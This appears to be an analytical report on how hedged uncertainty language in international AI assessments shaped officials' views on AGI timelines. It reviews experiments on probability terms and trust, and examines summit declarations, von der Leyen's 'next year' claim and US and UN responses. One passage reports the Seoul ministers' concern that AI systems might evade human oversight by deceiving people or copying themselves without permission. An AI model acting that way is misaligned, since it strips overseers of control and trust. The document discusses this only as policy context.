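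*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) describes lists of probability terms based on evidence of how people interpret them. Readers understood these lists better than those used by the IPCC and by American and British intelligence bodies. In a paper for an IPCC meeting, Budescu (2016) suggested that authors print a default range beside each term and narrow it when the data allow. For example, "likely" might normally mean 60–85%, but a particular sentence could say "likely (65–75%)".

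### What numbers do to officials

Officials have misread vague words, with serious consequences. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed privately that a plan to invade Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

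Many officials nevertheless distrust numbers, because a percentage can look more scientific than the judgement behind it. If this were the main effect of using numbers, they should make officials readier to act and less interested in further evidence. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 people in two advanced military education programmes. About 62% were active-duty American officers at roughly the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilian officials.

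Participants read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue, and rated on seven-point scales their support for going ahead and their support for waiting for more information. The researchers randomly chose who saw the probabilities as words and who saw percentages.

| Sample | What they judged | Effect of numbers on support for acting | Effect on support for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 officials | One hostage rescue, with middling odds | Fell from 5.33 to 4.52 | Rose from 3.14 to 4.11 |
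| 208 officials | A hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid, with varying odds | Fell by 0.10, not significant | Rose |
| 1,458 members of the public | The same three operations | Fell by 0.45 | Rose |

Numbers made people more cautious, not less, as the critics had feared. In the sample of 199, both changes were about half a standard deviation, which is sizeable for a change of wording. But the evidence on officials' support for action depends heavily on one scenario. When given numbers, the 208 officials were also less willing to approve the hostage rescue with middling odds, by 0.92 points, but their support did not change significantly in any of the other eight versions they judged.

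It is unclear how this applies to AI. In a hostage rescue, the cautious choice is to wait for better intelligence. An official who reads that AGI has a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 might think caution means imposing safety rules at once, or gathering more evidence before spending money. The experiment suggests that a number would make her think harder about the chance of being wrong, but it doesn't show which mistake she would try to avoid.

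Friedman and colleagues also found a drawback to using numbers. When they asked people for estimates on 35 foreign policy questions, those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who answered in words, especially if they were poor forecasters. An assessment that prints probabilities would therefore do better to take them from a survey or from practised forecasters than from its own drafting team. Training may also help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

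Officials may interpret the AI reports' vocabulary differently depending on their training. A US intelligence guideline that Friedman and colleagues reproduce puts "could", "may" and "possible" in the same group as "unknown" and "unable to assess". An analyst who learned to read that way would take "AI systems could soon help people develop biological weapons" as a statement with no probability attached, while someone without that training might well read it as a warning.

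### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A panel might avoid publishing wide ranges for fear of losing authority. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust, using four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a figure for British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

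On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.52 without any hedge, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence by 0.55. Trust in the people who produced the figure barely changed with the range and fell by 0.21 with the sentence. The comparison is not quite fair, because the sentence gave readers less information than the range did. "Somewhat higher or lower" could mean an error of 1% or of 30%.

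In the second experiment, doubling or halving the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was, and neither did replacing "somewhat" with "slightly" or "a lot". People noticed the uncertainty but not how large it was. If officials read forecasts the same way, a forecast that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2100 may seem to them only slightly more uncertain than one that says between 2040 and 2050, unless the text explains that the first range is unusually wide.

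The researchers also ran a trial on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it about as much. All these experiments concerned facts about the present or past, which statisticians can measure. Readers may judge a range around an AGI date more harshly because it is a forecast.

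Later findings are mostly consistent with this. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people on COVID-19 figures. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the figure but had no effect on trust in the source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies showed no effect.

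Hedging can also preserve trust in a source that later turns out to be wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which people learned that a vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said. They lost less trust in him if his first message had admitted uncertainty. This matters for annual reports on AI, which new models can make out of date before publication.

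### What disagreement does

Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 papers with 68 experiments and 38,947 participants. They counted an effect as negative if uncertainty made people believe a message less, trust it less or feel less inclined to follow its advice. They concluded that open disagreement produced most of the negative effects and no positive ones, numerical ranges produced positive effects or none, and missing knowledge produced both positive and negative effects.

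The results in the review's table are a little more mixed. They include a 1995 experiment in which ranges raised trust but lowered perceived expertise, and a 2006 experiment in which disagreement about electromagnetic fields improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. By a count of the table, 29 of the papers tested the effects of disagreement, and the review classes 17 of those as showing negative effects. In about half of the 17, the main change was that readers became less certain themselves or thought scientists were less certain, which is a reasonable response to learning that experts disagree. In the rest, readers also became less supportive of the message, less trusting or less willing to act.

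*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles. Admitting missing knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement lowered it by 0.12. The second effect is tiny. Someone who has read about a disagreement will give a lower rating than someone who hasn't about 53% of the time. The meta-analysis also grouped numerical uncertainty with disagreement in this comparison, so numerical ranges may do more harm than the 2020 review suggested.

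*Conflictive Uncertainty* found a larger effect when it compared disagreement with vagueness directly. In one experiment on the effectiveness of a medicine, participants gave sources an average credibility rating of 49 when the information was vague and 38 when it conflicted. Participants' own certainty, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 45 to 33. Disagreement also made doctors less credible. They scored 62 when their information was vague and 51 when it conflicted, so participants rated doctors who disagreed about as credible as strangers who gave vague information.

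An assessment has to report a real dispute, but it could express some of the disagreement in numbers by giving a distribution of expert forecasts. These experiments suggest that readers may accept a distribution more easily than "some experts think this and others think that", though none of them tested the two versions on AGI.

The effect of disagreement on readers also depends on the subject. Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested all the kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*. Disagreement had some negative effects for climate change but none for the labelling of genetically modified food or for dangerous machinery. Climate change was already a political dispute in the United States, so disagreement about AGI may do more damage as AI becomes one too.

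### Experiments on AI itself

The closest experiment on AI timelines used dates without hedges. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults, as ScienceBlog reports. Three groups read forecasts that human-level AI might emerge by 2026, 2030 or 2060 respectively, and a control group read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses or whether they supported government responses such as retraining.

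If a plain forecast of 2026 barely changes people's views on policy, hedging can't have weakened the public's response much. Officials may respond differently, because preparing for such developments is their job and they can ask for more detail. The survey also covered only jobs, and people might respond more strongly to a forecast about weapons or loss of control.

Other studies of AI messages are less relevant to this question. *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, which Huber summarised for the University of Zurich, reached the conclusion in its title but did not test forecasts or expert disagreement. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a public poll on arguments that AI is risky. A reader commented there that adding counterarguments dramatically reversed the effect, which would be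 relevant if a proper experiment confirmed it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Because they had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, the result is weak evidence about officials, but it suggests that interested people's estimates can still change a lot. No study seems to have tested how legislators or civil servants respond to AGI forecasts or to disagreement among AI experts.

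### Three ways to act on "experts disagree"

An official who reads that experts disagree about the pace of AI could reasonably decide to wait. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030 and cause a £20 billion loss, which a £1 billion precaution would avert. Paying now is worth 0.1 × £20 billion − £1 billion, or £1 billion. If she waits until the experts settle the matter, she pays only if the early forecasts prove right, which is worth 0.1 × (£20 billion − £1 billion), or £1.9 billion. But if the delay means that the precaution averts only half the loss, waiting is worth £0.9 billion, and paying now is better. Waiting therefore makes sense if the dispute will end soon enough to leave time to act, and she can't tell whether it will from the statement that experts disagree.

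She might instead prepare for the worst case. If half the experts put the chance at 2% and half at 50%, she could plan as though it were 50%, because being caught unprepared would be the worse mistake. The review by Gustafson and Rice includes an experiment on genetically modified food in which disagreement involving government agencies made people think the risk was higher. Psychologists have found that people generally dislike gambles with unknown odds. But that dislike could also lead her to wait, since she may find the benefits of a new agency as hard to judge as the danger.

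An official might also pick the expert she already trusts. In one vaccine experiment in the review, reports of scientific disagreement made supporters of vaccination more supportive and opponents more opposed. In another experiment, on environmental policy, participants read that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed. More agreement increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists and reduced it among people who didn't. But when van der Bles and colleagues tested hedged immigration figures, people with positive and negative attitudes to immigration responded in much the same way. Those hedges described uncertainty in a statistic and gave readers no rival experts to choose from.

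Researchers could distinguish these responses with an experiment. They would first ask officials for their probability of AGI by 2035, under a stated definition, and which experts they trust. They would then randomly assign each official to read a sentence saying that experts disagree, the distribution of expert forecasts, or neither. Afterwards, every official would estimate the probability again and divide a budget among immediate precautions, monitoring and unrelated work.

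| If officials respond by | Their estimates of AGI by 2035 | Differences between officials | Their budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Change little | Change little | Move from precautions to monitoring |
| Preparing for the worst case | Rise or stay the same | Change little, or shrink if most move towards the early forecasts | Move towards precautions, even among those who think AGI by 2035 unlikely |
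| Picking a trusted expert | Move towards that expert's view | Grow | Follow the trusted expert |

The researchers would have to report more than the average. If half the officials moved up by 20 percentage points and half moved down by 20, the average would not change, and the sentence would look harmless even though it had pushed the two groups 40 points further apart. The researchers would also need to ask about budgets, because an official who waits and one who prepares for the worst might give the same probability.

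Recruiting enough officials would be hard but possible. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Guo and colleagues' 0.12 standard deviations, a study would need about 1,100 people in each of three groups. That is 3,300 in all, well above the 1,894 Friedman recruited. An effect of half a standard deviation, like the one in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, would require about 63 people in each group.

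## Did the assessments change what officials believed about AGI?

No study seems to have measured officials' AGI forecasts before and after they read an assessment, so the evidence comes from what officials have signed and said. A claim that an assessment influenced a statement is credible if four conditions hold:

- the official cites the assessment, or repeats something that could hardly have come from anywhere else;
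- the statement came after the assessment, or at least after the drafts that governments saw;
- the wording or position differs from what the same people said before;
- no nearer cause, such as a new model or a meeting with a company head, explains the change as well.

Citations don't reliably show whether the assessments changed what officials believed. Officials often cite reports to support decisions they have already made. They also pick up ideas from briefings without knowing who first had them, so a missing citation doesn't rule out influence. Officials also seldom say when they expect AGI, and without an earlier estimate, nobody can tell whether a later one reflects a change of mind.

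### Three summits

Each edition of the International AI Safety Report came out shortly before a summit, so the summit texts are a natural place to look.

| Summit | Latest edition | Who endorsed the main texts | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Interim report, 17 May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | First full report, January 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | No |
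| New Delhi, February 2026 | Second full report, 3 February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes |

The Seoul texts, reproduced in full in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), cite the report twice. In an annex on safety science, leaders affirmed that they would use "assessments such as the International AI Safety Report" to guide and align their policies "where appropriate". The annex, which the UK government published separately as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), also commits them to speeding up evidence-based approaches to AI safety. Ministers noted the interim report's publication and looked forward to the final version.

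The governments therefore endorsed the idea of a shared assessment but took much less from the interim report's contents. The leaders wrote of AI's "unprecedented advancements" and the ministers of "rapid advancements". Both phrases describe progress up to then, which the interim report also called rapid. Neither text mentions AGI, the three possible speeds of future progress, or the argument over whether more computing power would be enough.

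The ministers also called their subject "frontier AI", the term used at Bletchley, and described the interim report as a work on the risks of frontier AI, although its subject was by then general-purpose AI. If the ministers' staff had drafted from the report, they would probably have used its term. The dates also suggest that they didn't draft from it, because negotiators for 27 countries had presumably settled most of the wording before 17 May. Some negotiators may have known the report's contents in advance, since their governments' nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel had seen a near-final draft.

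The ministers' position was closest to the interim report's on the subject of loss of control. They recognised that AI systems might pose severe risks if they could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They wanted more data on AI with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", and said that governments must prevent its misuse in the meantime. The interim report discusses the same concerns, but so did the UK's discussion paper of October 2023, which is a plausible earlier source for the ministers' position.

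They also found a way to plan that relied less on timelines. They agreed to identify thresholds, the capability levels at which a model would pose severe risks unless someone reduced them, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. A government with a threshold can decide now what it will do if a model becomes able to help someone build a biological weapon, whether that happens in 2026 or 2040. But it still needs a forecast to decide how many testers to hire and when.

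The Paris statement had less to do with these questions. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January 2025 that barely mentioned AI risks, and reported that experts considered it a wasted opportunity. According to Business Standard (2025), the summit called for urgent action on inequality and for helping developing countries build their capacity. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* lists the first full Safety Report and the declaration as separate outcomes, which is fair because a summit can publicise a report without using its findings in the declaration.

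A government's refusal to sign the statement is also weak evidence of what it thought of the report. The UK refused even though it had commissioned the report and supplied its secretariat.

The second full report, published before the Delhi summit, described human-level AI by 2030 as plausible. In a commentary on that report for the think tank BISI, Aryamehr Fattahi (2026) called it "almost certain" that the leaders' declaration would address the gap between AI's capabilities and the safeguards on them. The declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not mention that gap, the Safety Report or AGI. It calls the arrival of AI "an inflection point in the trajectory of technological evolution" but does not predict where that trajectory leads. Its paragraph on security says that a deeper understanding of the "potential security aspects remains important", and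 recognises voluntary industry-led measures. Fattahi had correctly predicted that binding commitments were unlikely, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments of any kind.

The declaration's silence on the report and the future pace of AI is weak evidence that the report had no effect. The host chose development as the theme, and 90 countries had to accept every line, so the declaration was likely to avoid the subject either way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a declaration would mention either one 50% of the time if the report had influenced the governments involved, and 20% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who first put the chance of influence at 50% should then lower it to about 38% (0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8)).

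A government writing alone has more freedom. The Australian department's summary of the 2026 report concludes from the range of possible paths to 2030 that developers, researchers and policymakers need to adopt suitable risk management to prepare society for AI's effects. The summary meets the conditions on citation and timing, and it is one of the few official texts to treat uncertainty as a reason to prepare. But a web page that summarises a report will naturally follow it closely, and this one does not show that anyone in the department had previously expected something different.

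### Von der Leyen's "next year"

A speech is usually better evidence of belief than a declaration, because one person is responsible for it. In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, described a change in expectations at a conference on the EU budget. She said that when officials negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year" (The National, 2025).

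The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to ask what the claim was based on. After what the critics called a lengthy process, the Commission supplied its sources, which were statements by three company heads: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

On 10 November 2025 the council published an open letter to von der Leyen. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America. A week later there were more than 200, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). The letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces, called her claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive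 and ideology". RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that the signatories asked her to retract the claim, examine companies' marketing carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. They feared that repeating such claims would distort EU policy and damage the Commission's credibility as a regulator of AI, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

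The scientists were right to question the sources, because all three executives run companies that gain when governments think AI is about to become much more powerful. A public body that relies on their statements should at least disclose that interest, which is a reason to doubt the claims but doesn't make them false. The scientists' objection that the statements did not rest on "empirical evidence and formal proof" was less reasonable, because nobody can formally prove a forecast, including one that AI will take decades to reason like a person.

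Von der Leyen's phrase about AI approaching human reasoning is too vague to check, because she did not say what kind of reasoning she meant or how close AI would have to come. A defender could cite AI's Mathematical Olympiad results, and a critic could cite its trouble with reworded test questions. In any case, human reasoning is narrower than AGI.

She was right that many experts had brought their dates forward, but she exaggerated by how much. Her date moved 24 years earlier, from 2050 to 2026, while AI researchers' combined forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 14 years earlier between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. She would have matched the 2023 survey if she had said that some researchers think there is a small chance of this within two years.

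She spoke four months after the first full Safety Report described "substantial disagreement" about whether existing methods could lead to human-level AI. The EU had a nominee on the report's advisory panel. Yet this sentence shows none of the caution it should have shown if the report's hedged language had influenced her speechwriters.

The Commission may have cited company executives partly because they readily offer dates, while the report gave none and said that progress may be slow or extremely rapid. But survey dates had been public for more than a year and would have sufficed if the Commission had only needed a number. It was making a case about the EU budget, and "next year" is a stronger argument for spending money than "perhaps in the 2040s".

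The disclosure is limited evidence of what officials believed. Staff who have to justify a sentence months later may find support that nobody used when writing it, and a speaker may claim more in a speech than they believe. Shrishak and Birhane argue that the claim in the speech was not an isolated remark, because in its AI Continent plan the Commission also expected a leap in capabilities from the next generation of frontier models. Both are critics of the Commission, and Shrishak works for the council that published the letter.

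The EU's later policy doesn't suggest much urgency either. In 2026 the EU deferred the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Those obligations mainly concern uses such as hiring and credit, so the EU could defer them and still take the most advanced models seriously. But the deferral would be odd if the EU really believed AI would be reasoning like people that year.

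### Washington before and after the change of president

Before the first full report was published, some American officials already expected very powerful AI. In March 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, for *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (Klein, 2025). Buchanan said that the Biden team had been building a foundation for something that was "not going to arrive during our time in office", and that the next administration would have to deal with it for the sake of national security and economic strength. Klein described policy discussions that start from the premise that perhaps the most transformative technology in history will arrive in two or three years.

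The full report came out in late January 2025, after Biden left office on the 20th, so it can't have shaped what his advisers believed while they were in power. They had access to the interim report for eight months, but it gave no year for human-level AI. At most, they could have learned from it that some experts thought extremely rapid progress was possible. An expectation of two or three years must have come from somewhere else. Buchanan's remark alone is also vaguer than Klein's summary, since AGI arriving at any time after January 2025 would have come after his time in office.

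Expecting AGI soon doesn't settle what a government should do about it. Buchanan concluded that the country must be ready. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of AI companies, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that talk of imminent AGI gives governments an excuse to ignore the harm AI is already doing. In its view, both the Biden and Trump administrations helped American companies race ahead through investment, executive action and a failure to regulate. If that is right, an assessment that convinced officials that AGI was near might increase their support for the companies rather than their caution.

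An official's call for less caution doesn't show what that official believes about AGI. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). Someone could say that because they expected AGI within three years and wanted the United States to build it first, or because they thought AGI was a fantasy and wanted companies to focus on selling useful software.

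The most direct American response to the reports was to withdraw support. Bengio confirmed that US officials had commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 report but declined to sign the final version. The US gave no public reason, and the Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision. Officials knew at least some of the report's contents, and they may have objected to the findings or simply to joining.

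There is some evidence that the United States was retreating from international bodies in general. It left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. When it objected to the appointment of the UN's scientific panel in February, it said that it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. That reason fits the UN panel better than the Safety Report, because the report makes no recommendations and nobody had asked the United States to cede authority to it.

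Yet two weeks after the report appeared, the United States endorsed the Delhi declaration, so it was not refusing all international texts on AI. The declaration may have been acceptable because it contained so little about risk, which would suggest that the content of the Safety Report did matter. Or it may have been acceptable because its measures were voluntary and committed the country to nothing. Neither explanation requires the administration to have a particular view of AGI timelines.

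In June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, President Trump signed an order that set up a classified process for designating the most advanced models and a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. It also directs the Treasury to create a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. The International AI Safety Report had warned about hacking in February, but the more immediate cause of the order was the news in April that models could find decades-old flaws in major software. That news would have worried officials who had never opened the report.

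### "Do not wait"

When the UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said its single lesson was that governments and the public lose influence over where AI leads as long as it keeps progressing without common rules. He told governments "do not wait" and added that "we can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

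The panel's document was much more hedged. Guterres did not contradict it, because his lesson doesn't depend on a forecast. If companies set the direction of AI while governments hold back, governments lose influence whether AGI arrives in 2029 or never. But they would lose it sooner if AI progressed quickly, so the urgency of his advice still depends on the pace of progress, and he did not say what pace he expected.

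His remarks cite the panel, and he made them on the day of its report, but it is much harder to show that the panel changed his mind. He had convened an advisory body on AI governance in October 2023, and he had supported international rules for AI long before the panel met. A simpler explanation is that he already wanted governments to act and the report gave him a scientific source to cite.

Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) draws a different conclusion from the same report. It says governments should neither wait until problems are fully exposed nor act hastily without common evidence. The summary praises the panel for avoiding both simple alarm and simple optimism, and it discusses inequality between countries at length. It doesn't mention AGI or the doubling time for software tasks, although it reports that AI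 is improving faster than people can measure or govern it. Fudan does not speak for the Chinese government, but its summary shows how well a hedged text can support both readers who want to act at once and readers who want to go more slowly.

Other reactions were mostly about the panel's standing. The ITU described the report as a shared evidence base on which governments could build policy. Tanner and colleagues' reading list includes a critique by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others, who argued that the report does not establish the panel's independence. Officials who suspect that outside interests influenced a panel will probably give less weight to its view of the future, however carefully it is worded.

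Governments discussed AI at the UN's first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) counts delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers. Its list of recurring themes includes the AI gap between rich and poor countries, infrastructure and skills, human rights, and the protection of children, but not AGI.

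In his opening speech, Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and renewable energy for all AI data centres by 2030, and renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons. The American speaker, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, stressed adoption and economic growth. Roberto Viola of the European Commission, speaking for the EU, asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, according to Tanner and colleagues. The EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) records that he also called the meeting a unique moment, the first time all UN members had gathered specifically to discuss AI governance.

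After the von der Leyen affair, Viola's request for a baseline meant that the Commission was publicly asking for the kind of evidence that the scientists had accused it of ignoring. The open letter of November 2025 is at least as likely to have prompted the request as the UN report, which had appeared five days before it, and the EU had already supported common assessments since Seoul.

The consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. These rankings show priorities, but they can't show the effect of the UN report, which was published after the consultations. They also don't show when governments expect AGI. A government that expected AGI in 2028 might focus on safety, but if it had no leading AI companies to regulate, it might reasonably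 train its own officials first.

### Did the reports move beliefs, mute them, or supply the words?

The best evidence that the reports changed anything comes from Tanner and colleagues' summary of a meeting on 23 July 2026, which doesn't name the speakers. Participants saw international bodies converging on a common list of AI risks, and partly credited the Safety Report and the UN panel's report for this. The list included labour market disruption, biological threats, effects on people's autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. Several participants also thought the UN report had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building into safety and security.

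That would be a real change in what officials discuss, though not necessarily in what they believe, and AGI timelines are not on the list. The summary also doesn't show how many participants were officials, and people who attend policy dialogues on AI read these reports more closely than most ministers do.

None of these cases shows an official adopting an AGI date, or a probability for one, because of either series. This is unsurprising, since neither series offered a date. The reports could still have persuaded officials that very rapid progress was a serious possibility. Australia's summary and the ministers' interest at Seoul in AI that evades oversight are consistent with that, but it is unclear whether the people involved already thought so.

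The hedged language may instead have muted officials' concern. Evidence for this would be an official who became less alarmed after reading that experts disagree, or who cited the disagreement as a reason to delay. Vance comes closest, but in his Paris remark he dismissed worry about safety without citing scientific disagreement. Von der Leyen ignored the hedges altogether, which is evidence against muting. The experiments on hedged statements don't rule out a small effect of this kind, but public speeches are probably too crude a measure to detect it.

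It seems more plausible that the reports muted the issue subtly, by keeping the question of when AGI would arrive off the agenda without changing anyone's answer to it. Both series mostly avoided the term AGI, and the summit texts from Seoul and Delhi do not use it, so an official whose knowledge of AI came from these documents might never have had to ask the question. But summit negotiators had their own good reasons to avoid a disputed term, and officials could hear about AGI elsewhere by 2025, when the head of the Commission was repeating what technology executives said about human-level reasoning.

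In most of the cases, officials appear to have formed their expectations from company statements and new models, then used the assessments for shared language. UN News' *'The science is here'* reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, similarly credited the panel with giving decision-makers scientific language they could use from now on. His office helped set up the panel, so he had good reason to claim more for it.

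Company heads can also reach leaders more directly than a report can. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders had a working lunch with AI executives, to which France had invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, among others. A commission launched the next month included both heads of state and chief executives, Huang among them. An executive who says over lunch that AI will match people in two years gives a leader a simple claim and a chance to ask questions, while the Safety Report offers four scenarios with no probabilities.

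Relying on public documents favors this third reading, because they reveal shared vocabulary well, while beliefs may change in a private briefing and leave no trace in a declaration. The von der Leyen case is the only one in which someone made a government institution name its sources for a date, and one case can't establish how officials usually form their views. Parliamentary debates and committee reports may contain clearer examples, since members give reasons for their views and can press ministers for theirs.

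A researcher could also file more freedom of information requests, asking several governments for the briefing notes behind every ministerial speech that mentions AGI or human-level AI, then count how many notes cite an assessment, a survey or a company. If the notes cited the Safety Report but the speeches left it out, the report would have had more influence than its public record suggests. If the notes mostly cited company heads, as in Brussels, the report would have had less influence on beliefs about AGI than the praise for shared evidence at the summits implies.
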